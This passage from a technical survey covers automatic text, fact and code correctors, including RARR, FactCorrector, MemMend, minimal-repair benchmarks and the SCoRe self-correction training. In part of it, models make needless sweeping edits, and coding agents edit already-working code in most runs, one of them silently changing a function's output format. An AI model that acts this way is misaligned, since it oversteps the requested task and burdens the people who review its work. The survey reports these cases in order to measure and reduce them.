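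People also rank fluent corrections higher than F0.5 scores would. In SEEDA, a collection of human comparisons, judges ranked the output of 12 correction systems. Zhan and colleagues checked how well the standard edit-based scoring program, ERRANT, agreed with those rankings on essays about social media. The correlation was between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on whether the judges had compared edits or whole sentences. When two fluent corrections written by people were added to the 12 systems, the correlation fell to between −0.53 and −0.60, because the judges had ranked these corrections far higher than ERRANT did. Two extreme cases among 14 can distort a correlation, though, and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the systems, fell to about zero (0.02 and −0.14). So with the human corrections included, ERRANT's ranking was nearly unrelated to the judges' ranking rather than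 opposite to it.

It is less clear how much people mind a needless edit. Zhan and colleagues built a metric with a separate penalty for edits to grammatical text, where 1 means the same penalty as any other unmatched edit and 0 means none. They tuned it to agree with SEEDA's judges. For one set of judgments about single sentences, the best value was 0.02 on essays about genetics and 1.60 on essays about social media. These values are too far apart to show what the penalty should be.

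Zhan and colleagues also had experts label individual edits as valid or invalid, but the edits came from human corrections and revisions, so the share of valid ones doesn't measure how often models make valid edits. For the newer correctors there is hardly any human evidence. Karpo and Chernodub collected no human ratings, and neither did Diab. Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 50 of PoCO's outputs, which averaged 4.98 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. That is reassuring about typical sentences, but even if none of the 50 outputs had changed the meaning, the true rate of meaning changes could still be as high as about 6%.

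## Factual errors: patch the draft or rewrite it

A grammar corrector can usually find an error by reading the sentence, but a factual corrector needs evidence from outside the draft, because "The Wall fell in 1990" reads as well as "The Wall fell in 1989". Most factual correctors split the draft into claims, retrieve evidence for each claim, judge whether the two agree, edit the draft where they don't, and check the result. The choice between patching and rewriting arises only at the editing step, but the other steps often determine whether the correction succeeds.

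### One false claim, step by step

Later correctors still follow the workflow of RARR, a system that Gao and colleagues built in 2022. Its prompts include a worked example that starts from a flawed draft. According to the draft, the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep, which prevents a build-up of mucus. The 45-minute interval is the false claim.

1. A language model writes questions that cover everything in the draft, such as how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times, and the system keeps all the different questions.
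2. The system searches Google for each question, cuts five web pages into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage. Here the passage cites a small study from 2016 that found an average of about two hours.
3. The model writes down the answer that the draft implies (45 minutes) and the answer that the passage implies (two hours), then judges whether they agree. They don't.
4. The model names the faulty span and returns the draft with "2 hours" in place of "45 minutes".
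5. The system discards the edit if it is too large. Otherwise, the edited draft goes on to the next question.

The corrected sentence gives two hours as the interval during sleep, but the passage gives a general average and doesn't mention sleep. A patch that replaces only a number keeps any unsupported assumptions in the rest of the sentence.

The wording of the search also matters. When Gao and colleagues searched for a whole sentence from a draft, which claimed that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that repeated the claim. Searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led them to a newer article that named South Carolina.

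A draft can also distort how a model reads the evidence. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe images, sound and video. When asked to describe a picture of a wakeboarder freely, one model said the tow rope was attached to a boat that was not in the picture. The same model left the boat out when asked for a list of single facts. Across several such cases, listing facts cut the rate of invented objects by a factor of about 2.6.

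Their corrector, TIGER, therefore lists the facts in the input before any draft exists. It lists the draft's claims separately and gives each claim f a risk score,

r(f) = (1 − s(f)) + λ × c(f),

where s measures how well the input supports the claim, c measures how strongly the input contradicts it, and λ sets the weight of contradiction. TIGER then repairs a fixed share of the claims, starting with the riskiest. Because it rounds this share up, it selects at least one claim in every round, even from a draft with no errors. (Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that can stop early.)

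### What the agreement check protects

RARR edits the draft only where it disagrees with a retrieved passage. Gao and colleagues removed this check, so that the model revised the draft for every passage it retrieved. On factual answers, preservation fell from 89.6 to 82.6, and attribution rose by 5 points instead of 9. On reasoning chains, preservation fell by a similar amount, but attribution ended slightly higher without the check. So the check consistently helps preserve the draft's wording but doesn't always improve attribution.

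One draft stated that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved passage described ballast water as a major route by which marine species reach new places, which doesn't contradict the draft. Without the check for disagreement between draft and evidence, the editor changed the explanation from currents to ballast water. With the check, RARR left unchanged 90% of the factual answers that the evidence already supported almost completely.

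Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier systems: EFEC, the editor trained largely on Wikipedia, and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that revises answers after a search. Human raters judged how many sentences the evidence fully supported and whether the revision completely kept the draft's intent. The last column shows how much of the draft each system preserved, measured by edit distance.

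| Drafts | Corrector | Supported sentences, before and after | Intent kept | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 39.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3% → 30.4% | 26.0% | 39.6 |
| | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 89.6 |
| Reasoning chains | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% | 31.0 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8% → 27.0% | 40.0% | 46.4 |
| | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 89.9 |
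| Dialogue | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% | 39.4 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0% → 27.1% | 21.3% | 24.8 |
| | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 80.2 |

EFEC's revisions gained the most support from the evidence, largely because it shortened the drafts. One draft named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission and said the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. The report appeared in 2015, and RARR corrected the year. EFEC returned a single sentence saying that the commission was created in 2014. The evidence fully supports that sentence, but it leaves out the judge and the report. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the two earlier systems were not designed to preserve a draft.

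Even after RARR's edits, the evidence fully supported fewer than half of the sentences in the factual answers. RARR changed about 10% of the text. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of these answers by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, they changed only about 12%, so the small size of RARR's edits does not explain the shortfall.

Failures usually start before the editing step. Chen and colleagues examined 20 failures of PURR, a later system with the same workflow. In seven cases the questions did not cover part of the draft, and in nine the search did not find the best evidence. The editor caused only one failure. Letting the model rewrite freely would not have helped in the first 16 cases, because it would have had the same poor evidence.

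The workflow is still in use. *FastDC* (2026) speeds it up by offering the editing model the draft's next few words as a guess. In its example, a draft has a museum opening in 1997, but according to the evidence it opened in 1998. The model accepts the draft's "in", writes "1998", and accepts the rest of the sentence several words at a time. This should save more time when the correction changes less of the draft.

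### Editors trained on planted errors

RARR's editor was a prompted model with 540 billion parameters. For PURR, Chen and colleagues trained a small model. They had GPT-3.5 summarise search results for about 6,000 questions and then plant errors in the summaries, such as changing a head coach to an assistant coach or 23 years of experience to 19. This model learned to restore the original summary from the corrupted one and the evidence. Since the two versions differ mainly in the planted errors, it also learned to copy everything else.

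PURR's training data cost about $250. On factual answers, PURR raised attribution by 15 points, while RARR raised it by 9. PURR also preserved slightly more of the text (91.0 against 89.6) and took about two seconds per draft, compared with 40 for RARR.

Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to news summaries in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*. They planted errors by removing a phrase from a correct summary and filling the gap with one of a language model's less likely predictions. They left a fifth of the training summaries intact so that their corrector, FactEdit, would learn not to change correct ones.

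FactEdit still often rewrites correct summaries, as Balachandran and colleagues acknowledge. When it corrected every summary from one strong model, a standard factuality score fell from 46.3 to 42.3. Correcting only the summaries that a classifier had flagged raised the score to 53.1. The same classifier computes this score, which favours the filtered result, but a second measure also improved with filtering, from 78.9 to 81.7. Another summariser made few errors because it mostly copied sentences from the article, and FactEdit lowered its factuality score from 80.6 to 78.3 even with the filter.

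### Deleting, replacing or rephrasing a claim

A corrector that finds an unsupported claim can delete it, replace it with a sentence from the source, or rephrase it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. A verifier selected the same claims for each type of repair.

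One selected claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the 15 years but not the date. Deleting the claim removes both. Replacing it gives "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rephrasing it gives "She could face 15 years in prison." If a rephrased claim failed a further check, the system tried a replacement, and it deleted the claim if that also failed.

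| Repair | Claims kept | Answers judged faulty (Qwen) | Answers judged faulty (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Deletion only | 62% | 54% | 65% |
| Replacement, else deletion | 72% | 62% | 69% |
| Rephrasing, else the above | 79% | 65% | 71% |

Deletion scores best on factuality because the measure favours shorter answers. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a system could score arbitrarily well on such a measure by deleting more.

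The verifier was also wrong more often than right. Of the 2,584 selected claims that could be compared with human annotations, 1,549 contained nothing that the annotators had marked as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had found clean. Deletion kept 75% of the text in these clean answers, while rephrasing kept 90%. A milder repair therefore loses less correct text when the verifier raises many false alarms.

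These percentages are rough because the two judges in the table flagged about three quarters of the clean answers as faulty before any repair. Nobody asked readers which version they preferred. A repair can also keep most of the text and still change the meaning. In one answer about a restaurant, the system replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence about the menu.

### Rewriting the answer around the marked claims

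FactCorrector rewrites the whole answer. Its critic builds a graph of which claims and retrieved passages support or contradict each other, and computes the probability that each claim is true. It marks a claim true if the probability is above 0.5, false if it is below, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. The rewriter receives the marked draft and the related evidence. The system keeps the new version only if its factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is higher than before. *RAC* (2024), an earlier system, instead corrects each false claim separately and then revises the text to match.

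Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector on answers to requests for simple explanations. People wrote half of the answers, and the other half were generated with deliberate errors. Precision rose by an average of 0.21 across four models, for instance from 0.70 to 0.93 with Mixtral. But the assessor that computes these figures is also the critic that decides which version to keep, so the figures may overstate the gain.

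Precision also doesn't show what a rewrite loses. If seven of a draft's ten claims are true, a rewriter could keep three of the true ones, drop everything else and reach a precision of 1. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues guard against this by also reporting recall, which counts supported claims up to a cap. Recall rose a little, so the rewriter did not just shorten the answers. But a new answer could have as many true claims as the draft and still leave out some of the draft's true claims.

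A small human study suggests that rewriting can remove correct claims along with errors. In 30 tasks, the drafts had on average 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones. The rewriter corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones, or about 1.6 claims corrected and 1.2 correct claims lost per answer. The rewritten answers were more relevant to the question than the drafts, but a relevant answer can still omit correct claims from the draft.

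Two other tests involved drafts that needed little or no correction. In the first, FactCorrector received 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting documents. A model judge rated the returned claim equivalent to the original in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. In the second, the drafts were answers to history questions, with a precision of about 0.89. FactCorrector left precision the same or raised it slightly, while most of the other methods lowered it. The worst result came from asking gpt-oss-120b to correct the answers from its own knowledge, which lowered precision by about 39%.

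The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that studies of revision report both the newly supported claims and whether the original's supported content was kept. The RARR and PURR papers report preservation figures for every test set. The FactCorrector paper reports them only for the human study and the 100 true claims.

### Patches and rewrites on the same evidence

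Comparing RARR with FactCorrector does little to isolate the effect of patching, because the two systems also differ in their models, evidence and drafts. *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) reports a controlled comparison using drafts that answer questions about long series of past conversations, as an assistant with a memory would have to. The evidence is the record of those conversations.

A gate first decides which drafts the editor sees. For a question q and an answer a, the rule is

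g(q, a) = not n(a) and [u(a) or ℓ(q) or length(a) > 20 words].

Here n is true if the answer is just "No", u is true if it is a non-answer (for example, "not mentioned"), and ℓ is true if the question asks for a list or a number of things. The rule depends only on surface wording, not on an estimate of whether the answer is right. All other drafts go to the user unchanged.

The editor returns either a decision to keep the draft or one to three replacements. Each replacement quotes the exact words it will replace. The editor must also name the kind of fault and cite between one and twelve places in the record. A program then applies these checks:

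- each quoted phrase occurs exactly once in the draft, and no two overlap
- every cited place exists
- the kind of edit is permitted
- for some faults, the edit adds only a few new words (six for a missing qualifier, four for a wrong speaker)

If a proposal fails, the editor gets one more attempt. If that fails too, the draft stays as it was. Text outside the quoted phrases never changes.

The program doesn't check that the cited place supports the change. A corrector can cite the right source and misread it, as one did in the return-or-revise study when it changed Anne Boleyn to Anne of Cleves. But a separate check of meaning can block good edits. In one case, MemMend and a slower system with such a check both proposed replacing the broad answer "Nature" with "Sunsets", which was correct, but the slower system's check rejected the edit.

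To isolate the effect of patching, Shi and Li gave four editors the same drafts and evidence for the 886 questions that the gate had selected from 1,986. Two editors had to patch the draft, and two rewrote the whole answer. One editor in each pair had to cite sources. F1 here measures word overlap with a reference answer, and the judge is a model that rates accuracy, relevance and completeness.

| Editor | F1 | Judge |
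|---|---|---|
| Patch, with citations | 66.86 | 88.03 |
| Patch, without citations | 67.00 | 88.12 |
| Rewrite, with citations | 66.00 | 88.25 |
| Rewrite, without citations | 66.22 | 88.42 |

Patching raised F1 by 0.82 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 1.24. The editors received fewer than half of the questions, so the difference on those questions was closer to 1.8 points. Patches also beat rewrites by 0.4 to 1.0 points when Shi and Li applied the same gate and editors to answers from three other memory systems.

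The judge's scores instead favoured rewriting by 0.26 points, but the interval includes zero, so the effect on judged quality is unresolved. Without one category, made up almost entirely of questions that the record can't answer, the difference was 0.46 points, and that interval excludes zero. The two measures may disagree because extra words lower F1 even if they are true and useful. The patching editors had limits on new words and instructions to make small repairs, and the rewriters had neither, so patching's F1 advantage may come partly from brevity.

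Rewriting also did no visible harm in this experiment. A model audited 250 of the questions and found no case where any of the four editors had made an adequate answer inadequate. Harm did appear in a second test, where an editor could freely rewrite every answer to 451 questions about records of an agent's past work.

| Policy | Answers sent to the editor | Repairs | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and patches | 57 | 3 | 0 |
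| Patches only | 451 | 3 | 1 |
| Free revision | 451 | 3 | 34 |
| Critique, then rewrite | 451 | 6 | 23 |

With the gate in place, rewriting gave one more correct answer than leaving every draft alone. Either safeguard seems to prevent most of the harm, and free rewriting seems dangerous mainly when it runs on every draft. But there were very few repairs, and the free editors also had different instructions.

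The savings came from the gate, since the patching and rewriting editors in the controlled comparison used nearly identical numbers of model calls. In the main test, the gate cut revision calls by 54%, from 2,046 to 938. F1 stayed about the same, but the judge's score fell by 0.67 points. MemMend used 62% fewer revision calls than the slower system that checks meaning, and it scored higher on both measures. The two savings fall to 19% and 24% when the count includes the calls that produced the drafts.

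Most of the gate's value came from the rule that selects drafts that decline to answer. Removing it lowered F1 by 2.5 points, while removing the length rule made almost no difference. So MemMend improved the answers largely by finding information that the draft had reported as missing, and only partly by correcting false claims.

### A later sentence that contradicts the correction

A correct patch can still leave the draft inconsistent. In an example from *EditPropBench*, the number of documents in a manuscript changes from 215 to 80, but a later sentence still describes "a few hundred items". An audit of 199 recent papers on language technology found that 37% contain descriptive claims that, like this one, depend on a number elsewhere in the text.

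In a mixed test, a find-and-replace program that targeted the old value and its usual labels updated 75% of the dependent statements, and GPT-5-mini updated 90%. Asking for a plan first does not always help, and it lowered the best model's score by 15 points on statements that only imply the old value or put it in other words.

The factual pipeline is poorly suited to this problem. RARR does pass the edited draft on to the next question, but it checks the draft against web pages, and no web page shows which train a particular traveller should catch after a flight that lands on Tuesday. MemMend allows at most three replacements, which would be too few to fix the five wrong dates in that itinerary.

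After changing a fact, a corrector should therefore reread the whole draft for statements that depend on it and patch them all at once. This needs no further search, because the corrector is only comparing the draft with itself. It should accept all the patches or none, because one missed date in a travel plan can ruin the trip. *LEDGER* (2026), a study of document editing, likewise counts a single broken reference as failure. If the corrector can't find or fix all the dependent statements, it should rewrite the affected part or tell the user that the draft is unreliable.

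### A conclusion that rested on the error

Gao and colleagues give the example of a draft answering whether Homer Simpson needs the fingers of both hands to count to five. The draft's reasoning was that Homer has five fingers on each hand, so he needs only one hand. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged, so the answer was still wrong even though attribution improved. On the set of reasoning questions that includes this example, RARR's revisions slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, which Gao and colleagues attribute partly to misleading evidence.

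Patching the conclusion is risky because the corrector would have to reverse a sentence while the old argument for it is still in context. The corrector can more safely remove the conclusion and the steps that used the false fact, then derive a new conclusion from the question and the corrected facts. If the new conclusion matches the old one, the corrector can restore the original wording.

There is some evidence for rewriting. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) had a model collect evidence and reason about it, then hid the reasoning and had the same model answer from the question and the evidence alone. One question asked for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. A method that retried its reasoning found both Humphrey's mother and her sister but named the mother in all five attempts, while the model answering without its earlier reasoning named the sister.

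Across two models and three sets of questions, fresh answers scored significantly higher than one retrying method in all six comparisons and higher than another in five. Fresh answers took about five model calls per question, compared with 35 and 12 for the retrying methods. However, these answers are only a few words long, so discarding the earlier attempt lost nothing useful. When correcting a page of advice, the model should rederive only what depended on the error. A fresh conclusion also can't make up for evidence that the search never found.

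### An omission with nothing to replace

Suppose a draft about bathroom mould recommends bleach but doesn't warn against mixing it with ammonia. Every claim in the draft is true, so a pipeline that checks it claim by claim will pass it. The corrector will catch the omission only if it starts from the user's question and works out what a safe and complete answer would contain.

An exact-match patch can still add a short warning by replacing a nearby phrase with the same phrase plus the warning. MemMend adds missing items to lists this way. Larger gaps are harder to patch. On 200 questions about the lives of fictional characters, Shi and Li found that repeated free revision beat MemMend on F1 (25.9 against 20.7) and on judged completeness (30.5 against 22.0), though it used 600 revision calls instead of 133. They conclude that exact patches can be too rigid when an answer must combine many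 records.

They also tried having a model plan what each answer should cover before the editor patched it. On 150 questions, this lowered F1 from 66.2 to 60.5 and the judge's score from 89.8 to 84.9. A list of supposed gaps can evidently lead an editor to make bad additions, so a corrector should add only what the question needs and the evidence supports. It should insert a missing sentence or two without changing the rest, but if most of the answer is missing, it should write a new version and then check that every supported claim from the draft is still there.

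## Training a corrector to change only what is wrong

Code repair allows a stricter test of minimal editing than prose, where readers can disagree about whether a sentence needed an edit or whether an answer left something out. Undoing a planted bug is the smallest possible repair, and the program's tests show whether a repair works. Developers can therefore measure a repair's success and size separately and train a model on both.

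### Four hundred planted bugs

Zhu and colleagues built such a benchmark from 400 tasks in BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python problems with reference solutions. Their software made one or two small changes to each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one or changing `True` to `False`. They kept the altered solution only if it failed the original tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the tasks can be fixed by changing one token, and none requires changing more than two lines.

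The function to which GPT-5.4 added 60 lines comes from this work. Zhu and colleagues gave that function to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task did not require a long repair. Newer models did not consistently make smaller edits than the ones they replaced.

Across all 400 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 92% of the functions with an average excess distance of 0.070, while GPT-5.5 repaired 81% with an average of 0.299. The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% restructured how data moved through the function (one repair could do both). Another category, changes to the function's outputs or side effects, applied to 35%. In one case, the original code wrote measurements to a file on separate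 lines, but GPT-5.5's repair wrote them as a single list. The tests passed, but any other program that read the file line by line would break. The 35% figure is rough because the labels five models gave a sample of repairs matched only moderately for this category.

Excess distance matches developers' judgments of repairs. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models wrote them. Where the majority had a preference, they found the repair with lower excess easier to review in 95% of cases and more faithful to the original in 97%. But a high excess doesn't always mean the edits were unnecessary. In a separate audit of 100 high-excess repairs, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and was unsure about 4.

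### Asking for restraint

The original prompt ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function, and Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over 50 model settings, the excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in every setting. The share of repairs that passed rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, so the added clause did not reduce correctness, at least on tasks where a tiny fix always exists. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's excess nearly halved, from 0.299 to 0.159, but it was still almost three times that of Opus 4.7.

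Stricter wording reduced the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, the clause lowered it from 0.123 to 0.074, a request for the smallest possible patch lowered it to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines lowered it to 0.024. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81% throughout. The three-line limit is safe here only because no task needs more than two changed lines, and on other code it would rule out legitimate repairs.

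Reasoning and scale had mixed effects, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will make fewer unnecessary edits. With the added clause, reasoning reduced Grok 4.3's excess from 0.065 to 0.048 but slightly raised DeepSeek V3.2's. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

### Which of the edited lines were needed?

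Excess distance gives one number for a whole repair. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) instead plants up to four bugs in each program and scores each bug separately. Its main test contains 5,751 programs and leaves out any that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly.

To check one bug, their software applies the known fixes for all the other bugs, inserts the model's edit for this one and runs the tests. Recall is the share of bugs that the model fixed. Precision is the share of its edited lines that were needed:

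precision = lines needed for the successful fixes / all lines the model edited.

If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both but edits eight lines, recall is 100% and precision is 2/8, or 25%. The benchmark is slightly more lenient, because each fix can be up to two lines longer than the known fix if the model's version needs them.

The researchers told every model to make minimal edits. These are the results for five of the nine:

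| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The ranking is still informative because the model with the most passing programs has the second-lowest precision in the table. Recall somewhat understates how well models that rewrite fix bugs, since a restructured program may contain no edit that corresponds to a particular bug. Zhu, Chai and colleagues inspected passing programs with imperfect recall and found that 70% were correct programs that had been restructured in this way.

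Low precision wastes a reviewer's time and can also make a repair fail. The researchers also inspected programs that failed their tests even though some of the model's edits were right. In 39% of these, the model had fixed every planted bug but broken something else, so the program would have passed without the unneeded edits.

Without the instruction to edit minimally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Extra attempts with test results and error messages raised the pass rate, but precision stayed about the same or got worse. This makes sense because a failed test is evidence of an error but doesn't show whether an edit was unnecessary. Models probably have to be trained to edit minimally if developers don't want to ask for it each time.

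### A reward that charges for edits

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs each. They compared four methods:

- Supervised training, in which the model imitates the exact repair.
- Rejection sampling, in which the model writes eight repairs of each program and then imitates the three smallest that work.
- Preference training, in which the model learns to prefer the smallest of its working repairs to the largest.
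- Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 16 repairs and receives a reward for each.

As described earlier, a working repair receives a reward of 0.1 minus the excess distance, and a failed repair receives −0.2. For example, a buggy function might have 100 tokens, one of them wrong.

| Returned version | Distance from the draft | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fix | 1/100 = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
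| Fix plus two other changed tokens | 3/100 = 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Working rewrite, 150 tokens long, 75 edits | 75/150 = 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.39 |
| Unchanged draft | 0.00 | – | −0.20 |

The unchanged draft earns −0.20 because it still fails the tests. The rewrite works but earns even less. Ranking the unchanged draft above a working rewrite is reasonable here because a small repair always exists. It would be strange in a corrector for dangerous advice, where a clumsy correction is better than none. The formula would not penalise a large rewrite of a draft that was wrong throughout, provided the developer knew how much change that draft needed.

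After training, the researchers tested each model on the kinds of bug in its training data and on 20 new kinds. Each cell gives the pass rate and then the average excess of the repairs that passed. The last column instead gives the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Familiar bugs | New kinds of bug | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|
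| Supervised | 93.2% / 0.002 | 45.8% / −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% / 0.100 | 78.0% / 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference | 75.2% / 0.021 | 78.7% / 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% / 0.046 | 78.2% / 0.050 | +0.6 |

After supervised training, the model fixed nearly all the familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the new ones. It made very few unnecessary changes on new bugs, but this was measured only on the minority of repairs that worked. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to the bugs in its training data. Each program had a single right output, which the model could produce by learning to spot and undo a short list of alterations. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own repairs and gets a good reward for any small one that works, so it has less to gain from memorising particular bugs.

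The rejection-sampling result complicates this explanation. Rejection sampling is also supervised training, but its targets were repairs the model had written itself, and the model's pass rate held up on new bugs. So the main problem may have been the machine-made targets rather than imitation. Rejection sampling still left twice as much excess editing as reinforcement learning, and the model lost some general ability.

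Reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to avoid unnecessary changes rather than to find more bugs. In a repeat of the experiment with exactly one bug per program, the untrained model passed 74.5% with an excess of 0.089, and the model trained with reinforcement learning passed 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. The preference-trained model passed only 64.0%. Training a small add-on while keeping the model's weights fixed gave nearly the same result as full training. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that minimal editing is a stylistic preference, not a new skill.

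The preference carried over to real bugs in Java, a language not used in training. The average repair shrank from 52 token edits to 35, while the pass rate stayed at about 7%, which is still too low for the model to be a useful corrector.

### A penalty that cannot outweigh correctness

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke and colleagues (2026) designed a gentler reward. They began by training models on correctness alone. The models fixed more bugs as training went on, but their edits grew until they amounted to more than 60% of the length of the buggy program. Ke and colleagues then changed the reward to

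reward = 1 − β × P for a working repair, and 0 for one that fails.

P is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much a repair changes compared with the model's other working repairs of the same program, so the developer doesn't need to know the smallest fix. In the best version, β was 0.05, and the penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts on that program passed.

With these settings, a working repair earns at least 0.95 however large it is, so it always scores higher than a failed one. The training method compares each attempt with the others on the same program and, in its standard form, scales the differences by how much the rewards vary. When every attempt passes, the rewards differ only because of repair size, so even a penalty of at most 0.05 has a large effect.

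Ke and colleagues counted the repairs that pass the tests and change no more lines than the reference fix. The table gives the pass rate and then this stricter rate for a 7-billion-parameter model. Verilog is a language for describing hardware.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | Verilog |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.3% / 60.7% | 57.4% / 36.7% |
| Asked to make minimal changes | 87.2% / 66.5% | 57.1% / 38.0% |
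| Trained on correctness alone | 89.8% / 47.4% | 68.4% / 8.5% |
| Trained with the edit penalty | 91.2% / 81.6% | 68.7% / 68.1% |

Training on correctness alone raised the Verilog pass rate by 11 points, but only about one in eight working repairs was minimal. With the penalty, nearly all working repairs were minimal. The Python result is stronger evidence because people planted its test bugs by hand, while models planted the Verilog bugs in programs from the same dataset as the training data.

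One of the Python tasks shows why a smaller repair can also be more reliable. The function should round halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15, but the buggy version rounded them towards zero. The model trained with the penalty only swapped the two rounding operations. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the whole function and got negative halves wrong.

Strengthening the penalty by raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8% and the strict rate from 81.6% to 77.9%. When Ke and colleagues applied the penalty from the start with β at 0.05, the model did almost as well (90.7% and 81.7%), so their figures hardly support their argument that penalising edits too early makes a model neglect correctness.

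The training may also make a model's attempts more alike. On Python, a 3-billion-parameter model passed 79.1% of the time with a single attempt after training, up from 53.8%. With ten attempts, it solved 81.1% of the tasks, down from 86.5% before training. That drop matters for systems that generate many candidates and choose among them, but not for a corrector that returns its first version.

Both groups trained only on faulty programs, so returning a draft unchanged was always a failure. Their results don't show what these models would do with code that already works. General coding agents often edit such code needlessly. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), researchers fixed a bug before the agent started but still gave it the old bug report. All four models edited the working code in 60–90% of runs. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports needless edits in 35–65% of similar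 cases. The outdated report partly explains these edits because it implied there was something to fix, and a corrector's instructions can easily imply the same.

### When a corrector learns to do nothing

Training can also go wrong in the other direction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now long out of date. The model answered a mathematics problem and then revised its answer without being told whether the first one was right. The table shows results for several ways of training the model, as percentages of all problems.

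| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repairs | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers paired with right ones | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
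| SCoRe (described below) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitating successful revisions made the model even more likely to spoil a right answer, because every example it saw contained a mistake to correct. Adding examples that began and ended with a right answer fixed most of this problem. But when the researchers added such examples to the other dataset, the model stopped correcting mistakes altogether. It also spoiled no right answers, so a developer who looked only at the harm rate would think it was perfect.

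Kumar and colleagues also plotted how much each second answer differed from the first, measured as the edit distance divided by the combined length of the two. The untrained model sometimes made very large edits. After supervised training, the distribution was concentrated near zero, and many second answers were identical to the first.

Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model to revise its answers. A model can earn an equally high reward on the training problems by learning to improve its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, but only a model that learns to revise can fix its mistakes on new problems. In practice, both answers improved, but the second improved no more than the first, and the model soon rarely changed its answer.

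Their remedy, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the reward depends on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to what the original model would have written. The first answers therefore stay flawed, and the model has to revise them to earn more. In the second stage, the model trains on both answers, and the reward for the second includes a bonus of

α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1. If α is 2, a repair earns 1 + 2 = 3, a preserved right answer earns 1, an answer left wrong earns 0 and a harm earns −2.

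SCoRe changed the effect of revision from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. The model improved mainly by learning to leave right answers alone, which accounted for 14.4 of the 15.6 points, while fixing more wrong answers added only 1.2. Both parts of the method contributed, since the gain from revision fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

### Smaller models and separate correctors

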